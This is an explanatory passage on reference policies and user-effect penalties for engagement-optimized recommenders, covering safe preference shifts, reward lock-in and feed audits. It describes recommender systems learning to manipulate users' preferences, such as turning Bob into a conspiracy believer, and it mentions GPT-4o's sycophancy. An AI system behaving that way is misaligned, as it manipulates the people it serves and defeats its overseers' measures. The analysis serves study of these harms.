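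Collecting the data is expensive. To estimate how a new policy $\pi$ would perform from data that a random policy $\pi_0$ collected, a developer can use importance sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,r\right].$$

Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, stress that this works only if the logging policy could have taken every action the new policy might take. Even then, most of the log may be nearly worthless. For a log of $n$ recommendations, a standard estimate of the effective sample size comes to about

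$$\frac{n}{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

This is the chi-squared divergence from the previous section, used for a different purpose. For a policy that spreads its recommendations evenly over the 50 suitable items, the divergence from uniform exposure is 199, so a million random recommendations carry about as much information as 5,000 from the policy. About 995,000 of the random recommendations would show users unsuitable items.

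Platforms can limit the annoyance by randomizing less. Jeunen and colleagues, at the social media company ShareChat, randomize the weights in the ranking formula rather than the items. The formula adds up scores for objectives such as predicted clicks and shares, and the weights set how much each score counts. The feed stays relevant, but the same engagement predictions still select its items, so this light randomization loses most of the independence wanted in a reference. Jeunen and colleagues also advise against drawing the weights uniformly from a range around their current values. The data then contain nothing from outside the range, and very little from near its center when there are many weights. With ten weights, fewer than one draw in a thousand has all ten in the middle half of their ranges.

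University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* gives some idea of how random selection affects people, using small artificial feeds. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short argumentative posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after seeing three posts each, chosen at random or by one of four ranking rules. The personalized engagement rule, which picked posts that a reader's own political side had approved, left beliefs more polarized and less accurate than any of the alternatives, including random selection. But a rule designed to improve accuracy did better than random selection. Because all 72 posts were on topic, the experiment did not test the main problem with random exposure, which is irrelevance.

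### A snapshot from before heavy optimization

Language-model developers can return to a pretrained model when later training goes wrong. A recommender's nearest equivalent would be a saved copy of an early policy. In the example of the platform that retrained ten times, the manipulative share rose from 5% to 28%. With the same reward, the share would have been about 6% if every release had used the original model as its reference.

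An old snapshot of the recommender can serve as the reference only if the platform kept it and it predates the optimization for engagement. Both conditions are hard to meet. Even the first OneRec model, for instance, imitated a cascade that engineers had already tuned for engagement. If a company goes back far enough, it may find a chronological feed or an edited front page, and the snapshot then has the same defects as those candidates. A snapshot optimized for clicks is independent of a new reward for watch time only to the extent that the items with the most clicks differ from those with the most watch time.

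Old models also go stale. A video uploaded yesterday had no identifier when the snapshot was made. Generative recommenders reduce this problem because items with similar content share their first codes, so an old model can give some probability to a new cooking video if the coding scheme hasn't changed. It can do much less with a format or news event that didn't exist at the time. User histories change too, so after several years of new recommenders, the snapshot receives inputs unlike any it was trained on.

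### Editors' selections

Editors can supply a reference by vetoing items from the existing feed or by choosing items from the whole catalogue. Vetoing produces the old policy with some items missing. If editors catch 90% of the manipulative items and wrongly reject 5% of the rest, the manipulative share falls from 30% to 4.3%, but the remaining items keep their old proportions. A documentary that the old system almost never showed therefore stays rare. Editors who choose from the whole catalogue can give the documentary a larger share, and their selection is independent of engagement as long as they don't choose by audience figures.

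The strongest argument for editors is accountability. An editor can explain a choice, publish the criteria behind it and correct it after a complaint. Nobody can do this for a frequency in a log. But editors' choices also reflect their political views, tastes and employers, and may differ from what users want. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, adding credible news reduced hostility the most but gave users a worse experience.

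Editors also can't choose separately for millions of people, and if everyone shares one list, the penalty discourages personalization. If chess makes up 1% of the list, a feed that gives an enthusiast 50% chess is 1.6 nats from the reference. That is more than four times the distance that results from removing manipulative items that make up 30% of a reference. It makes more sense for editors to approve items and for another distribution to set how often each person sees them. On a platform where users upload videos faster than anyone can watch them, a model has to extend the editors' judgments to new items, and its mistakes become part of the reference.

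### Logs reweighted toward what users endorse

The definition of a manipulative tendency turns on whether users would endorse the influence, so the most direct remedy is to ask them. Let $g(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a user with history $x$ would, if asked, endorse having been shown item $y$. The reweighted reference is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{log}}(y\mid x)\,g(y\mid x).$$

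If the old feed was 30% manipulative, and users endorse 20% of manipulative items and 80% of the others, the manipulative share of the new reference is about 10%. Some manipulative items remain because users endorse some of them and because the old feed contained so many.

Putting this reference into the formula for the best policy under a reverse KL penalty gives

$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{log}}\;g\;e^{r/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{log}}\;e^{(r+\beta\log g)/\beta}.$$

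So reweighting the reference by $g$ has the same effect as keeping the old reference and adding $\beta \log g$ to the reward. In the example, the reweighting subtracts $1.39\beta$ from the reward of each manipulative item relative to the others. Finding a better reference this way is no easier than correcting the reward, since both require the platform to know what users endorse.

The two options behave differently when the developer changes $\beta$. In the reference, $g$ multiplies an item's odds once, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the survey model makes an item look twice as welcome as it is, the item's odds only double. The effect of a separate reward term of fixed size grows as $\beta$ falls, and so does the effect of its errors, which training can then exploit. But when $\beta$ is small, a strong engagement reward easily outweighs the survey evidence in the reference. A cautious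 developer might use both, with a modest reward term for endorsement and a reweighted reference to limit the damage from mistakes in that term.

Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose that users who would not endorse an item are half as likely to respond as users who would. In the example, measured endorsement then rises from 20% to 33% for manipulative items and from 80% to 89% for other items. This raises the manipulative share of the reference from 10% to 14%. The bias could easily be worse in practice, because people who scroll compulsively are unlikely to stop to answer a questionnaire.

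The timing and wording of the question also matter. In the Copenhagen experiment, participants rated the personalized engagement feed as more "insightful" than the others, although it left their beliefs the least accurate. People asked right after reading may report how satisfying a post felt. Asking the next day, or asking how they want to spend their time over the coming month, comes closer to measuring what they endorse on reflection, but fewer people will answer and they may not remember the item.

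Because answers are scarce, some researchers infer satisfaction from behavior. *MTRec* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader who clicks on a news story for its headline, feels uncomfortable after reading it, and then avoids the topic. The avoidance suggests that the click did not mean approval. The method models the user as choosing whether to click or skip. It assumes that users act to maximize their total satisfaction over time, and looks for a hidden reward that would explain the recorded sequence of clicks and skips. Training makes those actions as likely as possible while keeping the inferred rewards from growing too large. The method estimates a range of possible rewards for each action instead of a single number, since the same person may feel differently on different days. Existing recommenders then use the inferred rewards as an extra training signal.

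Inferring satisfaction from behavior should catch a disappointing item that makes people change their behavior, but not one that keeps them watching against their wishes. Someone who watches outrage clips every night and regrets it leaves much the same record as someone who enjoys them. Because the method assumes that users maximize their satisfaction, it counts both as satisfied. In a seven-day live test on a short-video platform, the method increased average viewing time by 7%, but this doesn't show whether it made users more satisfied or just held their attention better. A reference based on inferred satisfaction would therefore still depend largely on the engagement log.

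According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, European guidelines on protecting minors are the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit signals, such as clicks and scrolling, from explicit input, such as chosen preferences and survey answers. A platform that collects more explicit input for regulatory reasons could also use it to check an inferred-satisfaction model. It should test how well the model predicts the survey answers of people outside its training data, especially for items with long viewing times, because predicting their next click would only confirm that the model had learned the patterns in the engagement log.

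### A language model's judgment

A user could also describe their interests in words, for example "jazz piano, bicycle repair, less politics", and a general language model could score how well each item fits. A generative recommender's three-code identifiers mean nothing to such a model, so the developer has to supply titles, transcripts or images and convert the scores into probabilities. One way is to set

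$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; e^{s(y,x)/\tau},$$

where $s$ is the score and $\tau$ determines how sharply the reference favors high scores. On a ten-point scale with $\tau = 1$, an item that scores 8 is 20 times as likely as one that scores 5. As with surveys, this is equivalent to adding a term to the reward. Relative to a uniform reference, the term is $\beta s/\tau$.

The language model is an appealing reference because it didn't learn from the platform's engagement log. It can recognize a good documentary that the old recommender never showed and score a video on the day somebody uploads it. It isn't fully independent of engagement, since its training text includes clickbait and its later training may include user ratings, but these tie it less closely to the platform's watch time than training on the platform's own log would.

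Meeting the low-harm criterion is a more serious concern. The model scores an item mainly on its content and the creator's description, with little evidence of how the item affects a viewer over weeks. Creators would learn to write descriptions that score well, as they now learn to make thumbnails that attract clicks. An item can also match a stated interest and still be bad for the person. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage the mental health of vulnerable adults and minors. A reference that faithfully follows stated interests would show such videos to a user who asks for extreme dieting advice.

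Many users also won't write a description. Zhao and colleagues observe that people rarely give explicit feedback because of the effort involved, and writing a paragraph about one's interests takes more effort than giving a star rating. Those who do write one may list the interests they would like to have, and they can't list interests they haven't discovered yet. Running a large model on every pairing of user and video would also take too much computation. A platform could score only a shortlist, but if the existing recommender chooses the shortlist, every item it leaves out has zero probability under the reference, so the reference still depends on the old policy.

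### Mixing references

Since each candidate fails in a different way, it is natural to combine them. One method is to add up several reverse KL penalties, with weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one. The logarithms of the references combine into the logarithm of a product, which gives

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) - \log F, \qquad \hat\pi(y) = \frac{1}{F}\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{\alpha_i},$$

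where $F$ is the sum of the products over all items. The several penalties therefore amount to one penalty toward $\hat\pi$, the weighted geometric mean of the references, plus a constant that doesn't affect training. The constant, $-\log F$, measures how much the references disagree. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves this and notes that earlier work had solved only an approximate version of the problem.

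For two groups of items, the odds in the mixture are the weighted geometric mean of the odds in the references. For instance, equal weights on the 30% and 5% references give odds of $\sqrt{0.429 \times 0.0526} = 0.15$, or a 13% share. Bringing the share down to about 6% takes a 90% weight on the cleaner reference. The developer might as well use that reference alone then, unless the other one adds something useful.

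An item absent from any one reference is absent from the mixture, whatever its probability in the others. If one component is a chronological feed, for example, accounts the user doesn't follow can't appear. A very low probability in one reference also lowers an item's probability in the mixture, which can be an advantage. If the old log gives a manipulative format 30% and the editors give it 0.1%, the equal mixture gives it only 2%. But good items are suppressed just as strongly, so documentaries also get 2% if the editors give them 30% and the old log gives them 0.1%.

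Summing forward KL penalties, as several imitation losses do, gives the ordinary weighted average instead. An item then needs to appear in only one reference to receive a share. That share would be 15% in both examples above. The geometric mean suits a platform that wants to remove items that any of its references excludes, and the ordinary average suits one that wants to restore items the old system suppressed.

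A geometric mixture of references can be less defective than any of its components if their defects differ. Suppose that two references are each 30% manipulative, but the first has 28% of one kind of manipulation and 2% of another, while the second has the reverse. If they agree on everything else, their geometric mean is 18% manipulative. If they share the same 30%, the mixture is also 30% manipulative. Logs from two engagement-optimized platforms are likely to have similar defects, so pooling them would achieve little. Mixing an editor's list with a set of survey answers is more promising because their defects overlap less.

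A developer can also average the references and apply a single reverse KL penalty toward the result. This avoids infinite penalties but still restrains new behavior. For example, the reference could combine 90% of an endorsement-weighted log with 10% of uniform exposure over a catalogue of 10,000 items. Every item would then have a reference probability of at least 0.001%, and raising one item from there to 1% of the feed would add only about 0.06 nats to the divergence. Training would reduce the share of irrelevant items, which earn little reward, so the feed wouldn't be 10% random. This seems the most practical of the combinations here because it uses survey evidence where there is some and allows the new policy to recommend items that the old system never showed.

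| Candidate | Independence | Low harm | Usefulness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current engagement log | None | Uncertain | High | Abundant data |
| Followed accounts in time order | Partial, since recommendations led to some follows | Mixed | Good for followed accounts, zero for others | Exact |
| Uniform random exposure | Full | Depends on the catalogue | Very low | Exact |
| Choices from random exposure | Full from the old recommender, but not from engagement if clicks count as choices | Depends on what counts as a choice | Moderate | Costly to collect |
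| Early snapshot | Only if it predates optimization | Depends on the early system | Falls with age | Rare |
| Editors' choices from the catalogue | High, unless editors follow audience figures | Good, apart from the editors' own aims | Low for minority interests | Few items |
| Log reweighted by survey answers | Partial | Probably the best, if answers reflect considered views | High for items in the log | Sparse and biased answers |
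| Log reweighted by inferred satisfaction | Little | Uncertain | High for items in the log | Abundant data |
| Language model's judgment | High, but incomplete | Uncertain, especially for harmful interests | Good for stated interests | Needs users' descriptions and much computation |

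## Limiting effects on users instead of distance from a policy

Every candidate reference has defects, so one could argue that a platform should stop looking for a better one and instead estimate how the recommender changes its users and limit that change directly, since its effect on users is what matters. A new feed could leave people much as they were even if it shared almost nothing with the old one. Small changes to each day's recommendations could alter people a great deal over a year, and comparing occupancy measures would reveal this only if the platform could observe how its users had changed.

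### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to users' preferences. They start from safe shifts, the few changes that a recommender's designers have some reason to trust, instead of trying to define harmful changes. They then penalize the recommender when users' preferences depart from those shifts.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts in user preferences. The first is no change, which they call a very crude choice because people's tastes change anyway. The second, which they call natural preference shifts, is the change that would occur under a recommender that picked items at random. Ideally, they would compare users with people who could see the whole catalogue and choose freely from it. Random picks are a practical substitute, since they at least don't steer anyone. A random feed makes a poor training reference because it discourages personalization, but here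 it is only used to predict how the user would have changed, so the new recommender can still personalize freely.

To measure the departure, the method represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and the chosen item's features as another list $x_t$. The item's value to the user is the product $x_t \cdot u_t$, which also stands for engagement. The distance from a safe shift is

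$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t \cdot u_t \;-\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big],$$

where $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ are the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift. Suppose a user once valued outrage clips at 0.2 and now, after months with a new recommender, values them at 0.9. Each clip the user picks adds 0.7 to the distance. A cooking video that the user values at 0.8, then and now, adds nothing. So the measure doesn't penalize a change in taste as such. It penalizes a feed for content that appeals to the user only because their taste has changed.

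Let $V$ be the total value of the chosen items under the user's actual preferences, $V_0$ their value under the initial preferences, and $V_{\text{rnd}}$ their value under the preferences a random recommender would have produced. With penalty weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the objective is

$$V - w_1(V - V_0) - w_2(V - V_{\text{rnd}}) = (1-w_1-w_2)\,V + w_1 V_0 + w_2 V_{\text{rnd}}.$$

The penalized recommender must therefore suit three versions of the same user: the actual user, the user as they were at the start, and the user as they would have become with random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally, which corresponds to setting both penalty weights to one third.

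### What the simulation found

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each preference and each item was a direction on a circle, and a chosen item was worth between −1 and 1 to a user depending on how closely it matched their preference. The users' preferences started around 130 degrees. Their choices became more predictable near 80 degrees and much more predictable near 270, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting their preferences toward either point. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy. With random recommendations, their preferences mostly drifted toward 80 degrees, but a recommender trained with reinforcement learning for engagement moved them toward 270.

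The table gives the total scores for recommenders that trained on the simulated users themselves. A myopic recommender considers only the next pick, while a reinforcement learning (RL) recommender plans for long-term reward. The combined score is the sum of the other three, apart from rounding.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Combined |
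|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the RL recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised its combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalized recommender was trained to maximize the combined score, so that increase mostly shows that the training worked. The separate columns are more informative. Judged by users' initial preferences, the unpenalized recommender's feed had essentially no value (−0.08), while the penalized recommender's feed scored 6.21, more than the 5.28 it scored by their current preferences. The penalized recommender's "distance" from the initial preferences was therefore negative, which a true distance can't be.

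The loss of engagement is 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. For comparison, Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in app time as significant. A company would need a strong reason, or a legal obligation, to accept a loss anywhere near 30%.

The myopic recommender also pushed users toward 270 degrees, though less strongly, so a shorter planning horizon reduced the problem without removing it. A shorter horizon can also create a new problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets the next click but loses the user's trust later. A recommender has an incentive to avoid clickbait only if its horizon is long enough to include that loss.

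Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation that rewards manipulation, and they say that not every real setting will. The simulated users had to pick something from every list and could never close the app. The method also assumes that the designer knows how preferences lead to choices. In the model, users are more likely to pick items they value more, so someone who can't stop watching outrage clips appears to have a strong preference for them. Carroll and colleagues still got good estimates with a moderately wrong choice model, but their results worsened as the model became more wrong.

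A platform would also have to estimate preferences from logs. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer a user's preferences from past lists and choices, and tested it by how well those preferences predicted the next choice. They then used the network to simulate how users would respond to other recommenders. The network scored the unpenalized RL recommender at 8.91, although the true combined score was 6.33. Most of the error came from the comparison with random recommendations, where the network estimated 2.05 and the true value was −1.09, so it missed much of the harm that the method is meant to detect. It still ranked the penalized recommender higher, and a penalized recommender trained entirely on simulated responses reached a true score of 15.52, close to the 16.05 from direct training.

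That last result is encouraging, but the experiment's logs were unusually helpful. Half came from a recommender that chose at random among lists concentrated on different kinds of content. The other half came from one that showed the full mix of content 80% of the time and one of those lists otherwise. Real platforms' logs come from engagement-optimized recommenders, which leave out much of what a random one would show. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, in discussing YouTube's recommender, that no reweighting can recover an outcome that nobody observed. A preference model may therefore be least reliable when predicting the natural shifts.

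Penalizing a recommender's estimated effects on users does not remove the original reason for anchoring, which is that a learned model is reliable only near its training data. A recommender trained against a model of users' preferences could find feeds that look harmless only because the model is wrong about them. The recommender therefore still needs to stay near the logged data, and the penalty may add a second model whose errors training can exploit.

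### Preferences that earlier recommenders have already changed

Penalizing distance from users' initial preferences can also preserve the effects of past engagement optimization. On an established platform, "initial" preferences are those that users have when measurement begins, perhaps after ten years of recommendations. Suppose the user in the earlier example already valued outrage clips at 0.9 by then, and cooking videos at only 0.4. A feed full of outrage clips would add nothing to the distance from the initial preferences. A feed that brought the user's taste for cooking back to 0.8 would add 0.4 for every cooking video, so the penalty would discourage recovery.

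Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that earlier policies have already biased users, so a forward prediction will miss some unwanted effects. They propose using the log to estimate a user's preferences on joining the platform, then simulating how those preferences would have developed under another recommender. In the simulation, these estimates were somewhat less accurate than forward predictions. The method also cannot correct for influences from before the log begins, such as a user's years on a competing short-video app.

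The experiment on X suggests that this problem arises in practice. Turning the algorithm on changed users' political attitudes, but turning it off did not detectably change them back. A platform that compared existing users of its algorithm with similar users on a chronological feed would have found almost no effect, and would have missed any lasting change the algorithm had already caused.

Carroll and colleagues examined the theory again in 2024 and became less optimistic about safe shifts. They compared eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change, and found flaws in all of them. Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment loses 100 points when it first shows him a conspiracy theory and gains 100 each time afterwards. If it plans over three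 or more steps, its best policy is to turn him into a believer.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts out skeptical. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him a believer and converts him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every year may not help, because a believer will keep asking for the same content. Optimizing for initial preferences can also lead a system to change someone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimizes for this ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

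Natural shifts are better in one respect because they allow for change that would have happened anyway, but they don't allow for improvement beyond that. A recommender that slowly introduces someone to jazz may benefit them in a way that random recommendations never would. A stricter rule, which forbids any difference from the natural course of a person's preferences, leaves inaction as the only optimal policy in most of the examples. A rule that every version of the person must prefer the system to its absence has the same result, at least in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues also observe that changing the story behind an example, but none of its numbers, can make the same influence seem desirable. A formula that uses only the sequence of preferences therefore can't distinguish a person who has fallen for a conspiracy theory from one who has recovered from an addiction.

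Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider these rules too conservative, because influence on preferences is unavoidable and often welcome. One of their proposals is a budget for it. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the distance between a user's expected preferences at time $t$ under the new policy and under a baseline policy. A policy is acceptable only if

$$\sum_t \Delta(t) \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{at every } t.$$

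They intend the second condition to limit the speed of change, but as written it caps the total gap between the user and the baseline. This may be an advantage, because small steps can add up without limit when each release uses the last one as its reference, and a cap measured from a fixed baseline prevents that. One weakness is that the formula compares expected preferences, which might not move at all if a policy were equally likely to push a user to either of two opposite extremes.

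Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences already reflect a harm such as addiction. Someone then has to decide which changes count as improvements. Another of their constraints is that users would endorse the outcome, judged by the preferences they end up with. On its own, this would reward a system for producing users who approve of it, so they combine it with a limit on influence. The framework is a sketch, with no experiments and no suggested values for $B$ or $\delta_{\max}$.

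### Auditing a feed against a baseline

An outside auditor can't inspect users' preferences and may not be allowed to see their data. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes a test that requires neither preferences nor user data. The test compares the platform's feed with a baseline feed, which is what the user would see without the platform's filtering. On Twitter, this could be the chronological timeline. The default baseline is a random draw from content the user has agreed to see, such as posts by friends and followed accounts.

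The two feeds can contain different posts, as long as they are similar enough that the user would make similar decisions after seeing either one, such as where to eat or whom to vote for. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021) introduced this standard, called decision robustness, and first applied it to pairs of hypothetical users who differ in one respect, such as sexual orientation.

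1. The auditor invents a user and asks the platform to run both its own algorithm and the baseline algorithm for that user.
2. The auditor shuffles the two feeds, so that their labels play no part in the test.
3. For each feed, the auditor estimates the parameters $\theta$ of a statistical model that could have generated its posts, such as the average and spread of their political slant.
4. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the platform fails. It must pass for every invented user.

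Let $d$ be the difference between the two estimates. For feeds of $m$ posts and a model with $r$ parameters, the platform fails if

$$\frac{m}{2}\; d^\top I\, d \;>\; c.$$

The matrix $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely posts of this kind reveal the parameters. The auditor calculates it from each feed's estimate in turn, and the feeds fail the test if the test statistic exceeds the limit $c$ in either case. The limit is the value that a chi-squared variable with $r$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate the auditor will tolerate. The test doesn't need data on users' decisions, because if the feeds convey nearly the same information, decisions based on that information should be similar.

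The theorem behind the audit guarantees that, for long feeds, a platform whose two feeds come from the same distribution fails the audit with probability at most $\alpha$. This limits false accusations but not how often a bad feed passes. As a simplified example, suppose one number describes each post's slant, with a known standard deviation of one, and $\alpha$ is 1%. With 30 posts per feed, the platform fails if the two averages differ by more than 0.67. An algorithm that shifts the true average by 0.5 would pass about three times out of four. With 300 posts per feed, the cutoff drops to 0.21, and the same algorithm would almost always fail. Testing more users while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1% raises the cutoff again, to 0.36 for 1,000 users with 300 posts per feed.

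Cen and colleagues also prove that the audit costs the platform nothing if revenue doesn't depend on certain features of the feed and the platform can vary those features enough to make the test less sensitive to the ones that do affect revenue. They present this as an advantage, since platforms would resist an expensive rule and would have a reason to show more varied content. But if the audit costs nothing, the most profitable feed still passes. If that feed is profitable because it manipulates people, the audit would add varied content without removing the manipulation.

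The test's statistical model treats posts as independent draws, so the test also can't detect effects of their order or timing. Netflix's autoplay would pass easily, because the episodes are the same whether or not the next one starts automatically. Decision robustness concerns what people learn from a feed, so it can miss a compulsion to keep scrolling, which need not depend on learning anything.

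The baseline has the same weakness as initial preferences. Cen and colleagues concede that if a user enjoys conspiracy theories, the baseline feed will contain them, and so generally will any feed that resembles it. They accept this as a consequence of letting users decide, and recommend other rules alongside the audit. Their defense is weaker when the platform suggested the accounts the user follows. An auditor could examine those suggestions separately, as *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) does for Twitter. That audit compared ways of building up a list of followed accounts, using 20 accounts in matched pairs, with each pair starting from the same Senate candidate.

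Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object to other parts of the design. Because the audit protects even a hypothetical "most gullible" user, they expect it to raise too many false alarms and to forbid the slow changes of opinion that people normally undergo. It also examines a single moment, so a platform could behave well during the test and badly afterwards. They propose to follow feeds over time and to average the influence over many users. Following feeds over time is a clear improvement, but averaging could hide serious harm to a few people. If a feed strongly affects one user in a hundred and nobody else, the average influence is a hundredth of the influence on those users.

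Repeated testing seems necessary in any case. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that findings from such audits reproduce poorly and stay valid only briefly.

The legal argument for letting users set the baseline has also shifted. Cen and colleagues designed the audit for the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely shields platforms from liability for what users post and courts tend to strike down laws that define unacceptable speech. According to *AutoLike* (2025), a US appeals court has treated TikTok's recommendation algorithm as the company's "expressive product", which the First Amendment protects but Section 230 does not. The ruling allows some lawsuits over harmful recommendations to proceed, but treating the feed as the platform's speech may also make it harder to require that it resemble a baseline.

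### Penalizing known harms

A platform could subtract points from the reward for each kind of content or effect that it knows to be harmful, without using a baseline. Kuaishou did this successfully with viral videos. The method is simple, works quickly, and doesn't depend on what users were like before.

Limiting effects on users works only for harms that someone can recognize and measure. Cen and colleagues describe how hard it is to define harmful content, and warn that platforms facing penalties tend to remove innocent posts to be safe. Huleihel and Refael add that software for detecting harmful content improves more slowly than the means of producing it. Some harms also go unmeasured, as sycophancy did before OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

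Closeness to a reference was supposed to cover these remaining cases. Suppose the reference is an old feed that is 30% manipulative, and the platform can label two-thirds of the manipulative items. The engagement reward is higher by $\beta$ for all manipulative items. With a reverse KL penalty and no repair to the reward, the manipulative share rises to 54%. If the platform subtracts enough reward from the labeled items to eliminate them, the unlabeled ones grow from 10% of the feed to 28%, partly because they take over some of the space that the labeled ones leave. If the reference had contained only 1% unlabeled manipulative items, they would have reached about 3%. The reference therefore still matters after the reward is repaired, mainly for the harms that the repair missed.

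Measuring effects on users can catch some of those harms even if nobody knows which items cause them. Without relying on a preference model, a platform could give a random group of new users a baseline feed, as the experimenters on X did with existing users, and compare their sleep, mood, attitudes or regret about time spent with those of other new users. A trial needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the change in political attitudes on X. It needs about 21,500 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, the size of the alternative rankings' effect on partisan hostility. Large platforms could easily run such trials before each major release.

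The trials would still miss any outcome that nobody thought to include in the survey. Their results would also arrive weeks later, as a few averages for a whole policy. A company could use those averages to decide whether to release a recommender, but the training algorithm couldn't use them to identify which recommendations caused harm.
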